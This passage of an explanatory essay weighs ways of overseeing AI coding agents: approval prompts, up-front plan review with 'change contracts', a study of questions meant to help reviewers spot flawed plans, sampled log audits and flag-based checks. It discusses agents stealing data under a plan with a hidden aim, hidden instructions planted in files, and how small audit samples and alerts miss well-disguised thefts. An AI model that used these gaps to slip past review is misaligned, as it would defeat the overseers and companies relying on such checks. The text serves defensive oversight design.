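An approval prompt gives the reviewer a last chance to stop an action before it does harm, and it shows exactly what the action is. But there are many prompts, and each usually shows only one of many steps. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, so prompts may get the least scrutiny where agents have the most freedom. These are good reasons to ask about alternative plans only for irreversible actions, and to show the reviewer the earlier steps as well.

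Reviewing the agent's plan before it starts requires one decision per job instead of dozens, and the reviewer sees the steps together. People already reject plans far more often than single actions. Reviewers can also set limits at this stage. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues writes a "change contract" that lists which files the agent may alter and what it must not touch. For the backup job, the contract could allow data to go only to storage the company controls, and software could then enforce that rule at every step.

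There is little evidence that asking people a question about a plan helps them find its flaws. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, some did both, and the rest just clicked "Proceed".

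People who answered the what-if question accepted flawed work most often and people who identified assumptions accepted it least often, but neither group differed significantly from those who just clicked. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, which had the highest raw accuracy. However, it had the lowest accuracy in their statistical model, which allowed for differences between people and tasks. The experiment is therefore a weak basis for choosing either question. It also didn't test whether people can spot a plan with a hidden aim.

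A harmless plan can also lead to harmful actions, for example if the agent later reads a file containing hidden instructions. Even without an attacker, an agent can guess at something the developer didn't specify. Developers in Park and colleagues' study sometimes discovered such guesses only when they reviewed the result.

Auditing a sample of completed logs delays nobody, and a reviewer can spend half an hour on a matrix if necessary. The company can choose a sample size that fits its reviewers' time. But any harm has already happened by then, and a small sample will usually miss a rare theft. If there is one theft in 1,000 jobs and the company audits 5% of them, even a perfect auditor has only a 5% chance of seeing it.

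Samples are more useful for estimating the base rate, which is part of the break-even calculation. If a thorough audit of 300 randomly chosen jobs finds no harm, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided the auditors would have recognised any harm. Few developers seem to do this now, as only 20% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit agents' actions.

The extra steps are most worthwhile for cases that software or a colleague has already flagged. If theft is eight times as common among flagged jobs as among jobs in general, the same check is worth doing even when a theft would cause only about an eighth as much harm. Reviewers can also take an alternative plan seriously more easily when something already looks wrong, as it did to Freund when his logins slowed down.

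If reviewers check only flagged jobs, they never see what the alert misses, which is likely to include the best-disguised thefts. Most flagged jobs will be legitimate, so reviewers may also get used to dismissing alerts. A company that relies on flags would still need to check irreversible actions that weren't flagged, including the copy to the new storage location.
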